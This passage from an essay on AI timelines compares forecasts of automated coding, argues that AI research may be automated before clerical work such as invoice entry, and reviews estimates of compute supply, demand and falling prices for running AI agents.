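The AI Futures Project's forecasts change a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported little further change in August. The big revision in November relied most on METR's report, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2 times. The group's shift towards earlier dates seems justified, but its forecasts should have wide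 error bars because they can change this much in three months.

Neither group forecasts when most offices will use such systems. The institute's definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour for the same work. Few firms would pay that to have invoices entered, so the panel's milestone could be reached before an ordinary accounts department has reason to buy such a system. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also notes that forecasts about jobs differ partly because they depend on price, how fast AI spreads and how well firms adapt.

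If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, integration work should become a minor obstacle soon afterwards. An AI that could do all white-collar work could also write the procedures, run the tests and prepare the approvals. In the 100-workflow model, that could easily raise the approval rate from four workflows a month to forty. Firms would still have to decide, based on trust and liability, whether to let an AI give the final approval, and some might take years to decide.

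### Why AI research could be automated first

AI might replace leading researchers before it replaces the clerks who enter invoices, because much of research suits a model better, even though it is harder for people. *AI 2027* gives three reasons why its fictional AI company is good at automating research: the company concentrates on those skills, it can train models on its own code, and code is easy to check automatically. Mistakes in invoices can be harder to catch, since a wrong tax code may go unnoticed for months.

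AI companies also avoid most of the deployment problems other firms face. The people who build the model work alongside the people who use it, so when an agent misunderstands a local rule, someone can change the instructions or even the training. Researchers mostly work with code and command lines and use few old web portals. Failed experiments waste computing time rather than send money to the wrong supplier. To automate its research, an AI company only has to convince its own managers, whereas automating invoice entry across the economy means convincing hundreds of thousands of managers.

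AI developers also have a bigger incentive to automate their own research than a company has to automate invoice entry, which saves part of a few salaries. Making its researchers twice as productive may get a developer its next model months sooner.

A small comparison in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* supports this ordering. A staff member tried AI tools on real tasks and forecast when they would succeed. One task, moving an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack and Epoch AI's own website, is dull and needs no expertise. ChatGPT Atlas did some of it but handled the footnotes badly, and the staff member gave even odds of success only by mid-2028. Building an interactive web interface to a complex economic model takes much more skill, yet its even-odds date was earlier, in late 2027. These are one person's guesses, made with tools that are now out of date,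 but many people who have used agents for both kinds of work would recognise the pattern.

Planned Obsolescence found something similar in August. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the January predictions, while progress in everyday logistics was only roughly on track. The author thought agents were still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, because their unreliability and poor judgement would do real damage in a project of that size.

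One counterargument is that research involves more than writing code that passes tests. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks of AI research use unusually clean tasks with quick feedback. Choosing which experiments to run may be as hard to automate as work that depends on a company's unwritten rules. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research a good deal, but even a large speed-up leaves people doing part of the work.

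If AI research is automated first, office work should follow sooner than RPA's history suggests, because faster research produces better and cheaper models for everyone. But the gap could last several years, during which AI companies might be almost fully automated while most accounts departments still have clerks. The number of clerks still entering invoices would then be a poor measure of how advanced AI is.

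### Is there enough computing capacity?

Every running agent uses chips in a data centre, so the supply of chips limits how many can run at once. That supply is growing quickly. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026).

Demand for computing power may be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the capacity to run a given model was growing about 3.4 times a year and demand about 10 times, though it stressed that the demand figure was very uncertain. It expected a shortage soon, particularly for agents, because they send the model so much text with each request. By its estimate, the newest Nvidia chips then in service could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each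 request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. Such a shortage would affect computer-use agents that resend old screenshots at every step, because this makes their requests long.

By October the worry had partly reversed. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and Bye were unsure whether there would be enough demand for them all.

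These estimates count hours of work rather than output. If an agent took four times as long as a person on each task, the lower estimate would fall to the equivalent of 35 million employees. Data-centre delays could also postpone some of the capacity. But the equivalent of 35 million employees is still a large clerical workforce, and with run caching, routine office work needs much less capacity than these comparisons imply.

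A shortage would therefore slow office deployment mainly by raising prices. By Serafini and colleagues' figures, an agent that works from screenshots throughout costs about a third less per task than a US worker, so a price rise of about 50% would eliminate the saving. AI companies and software firms could pay much more for the same chips, because an hour of research or programming is worth more to them than an hour of data entry.

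Over the long term, however, prices are falling steeply. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the equivalent price for any earlier transformative technology. A firm that can't afford a leading model to process its invoices this year might get the same performance from a cheap one next year, and by then it could have worked through much of its approval queue.
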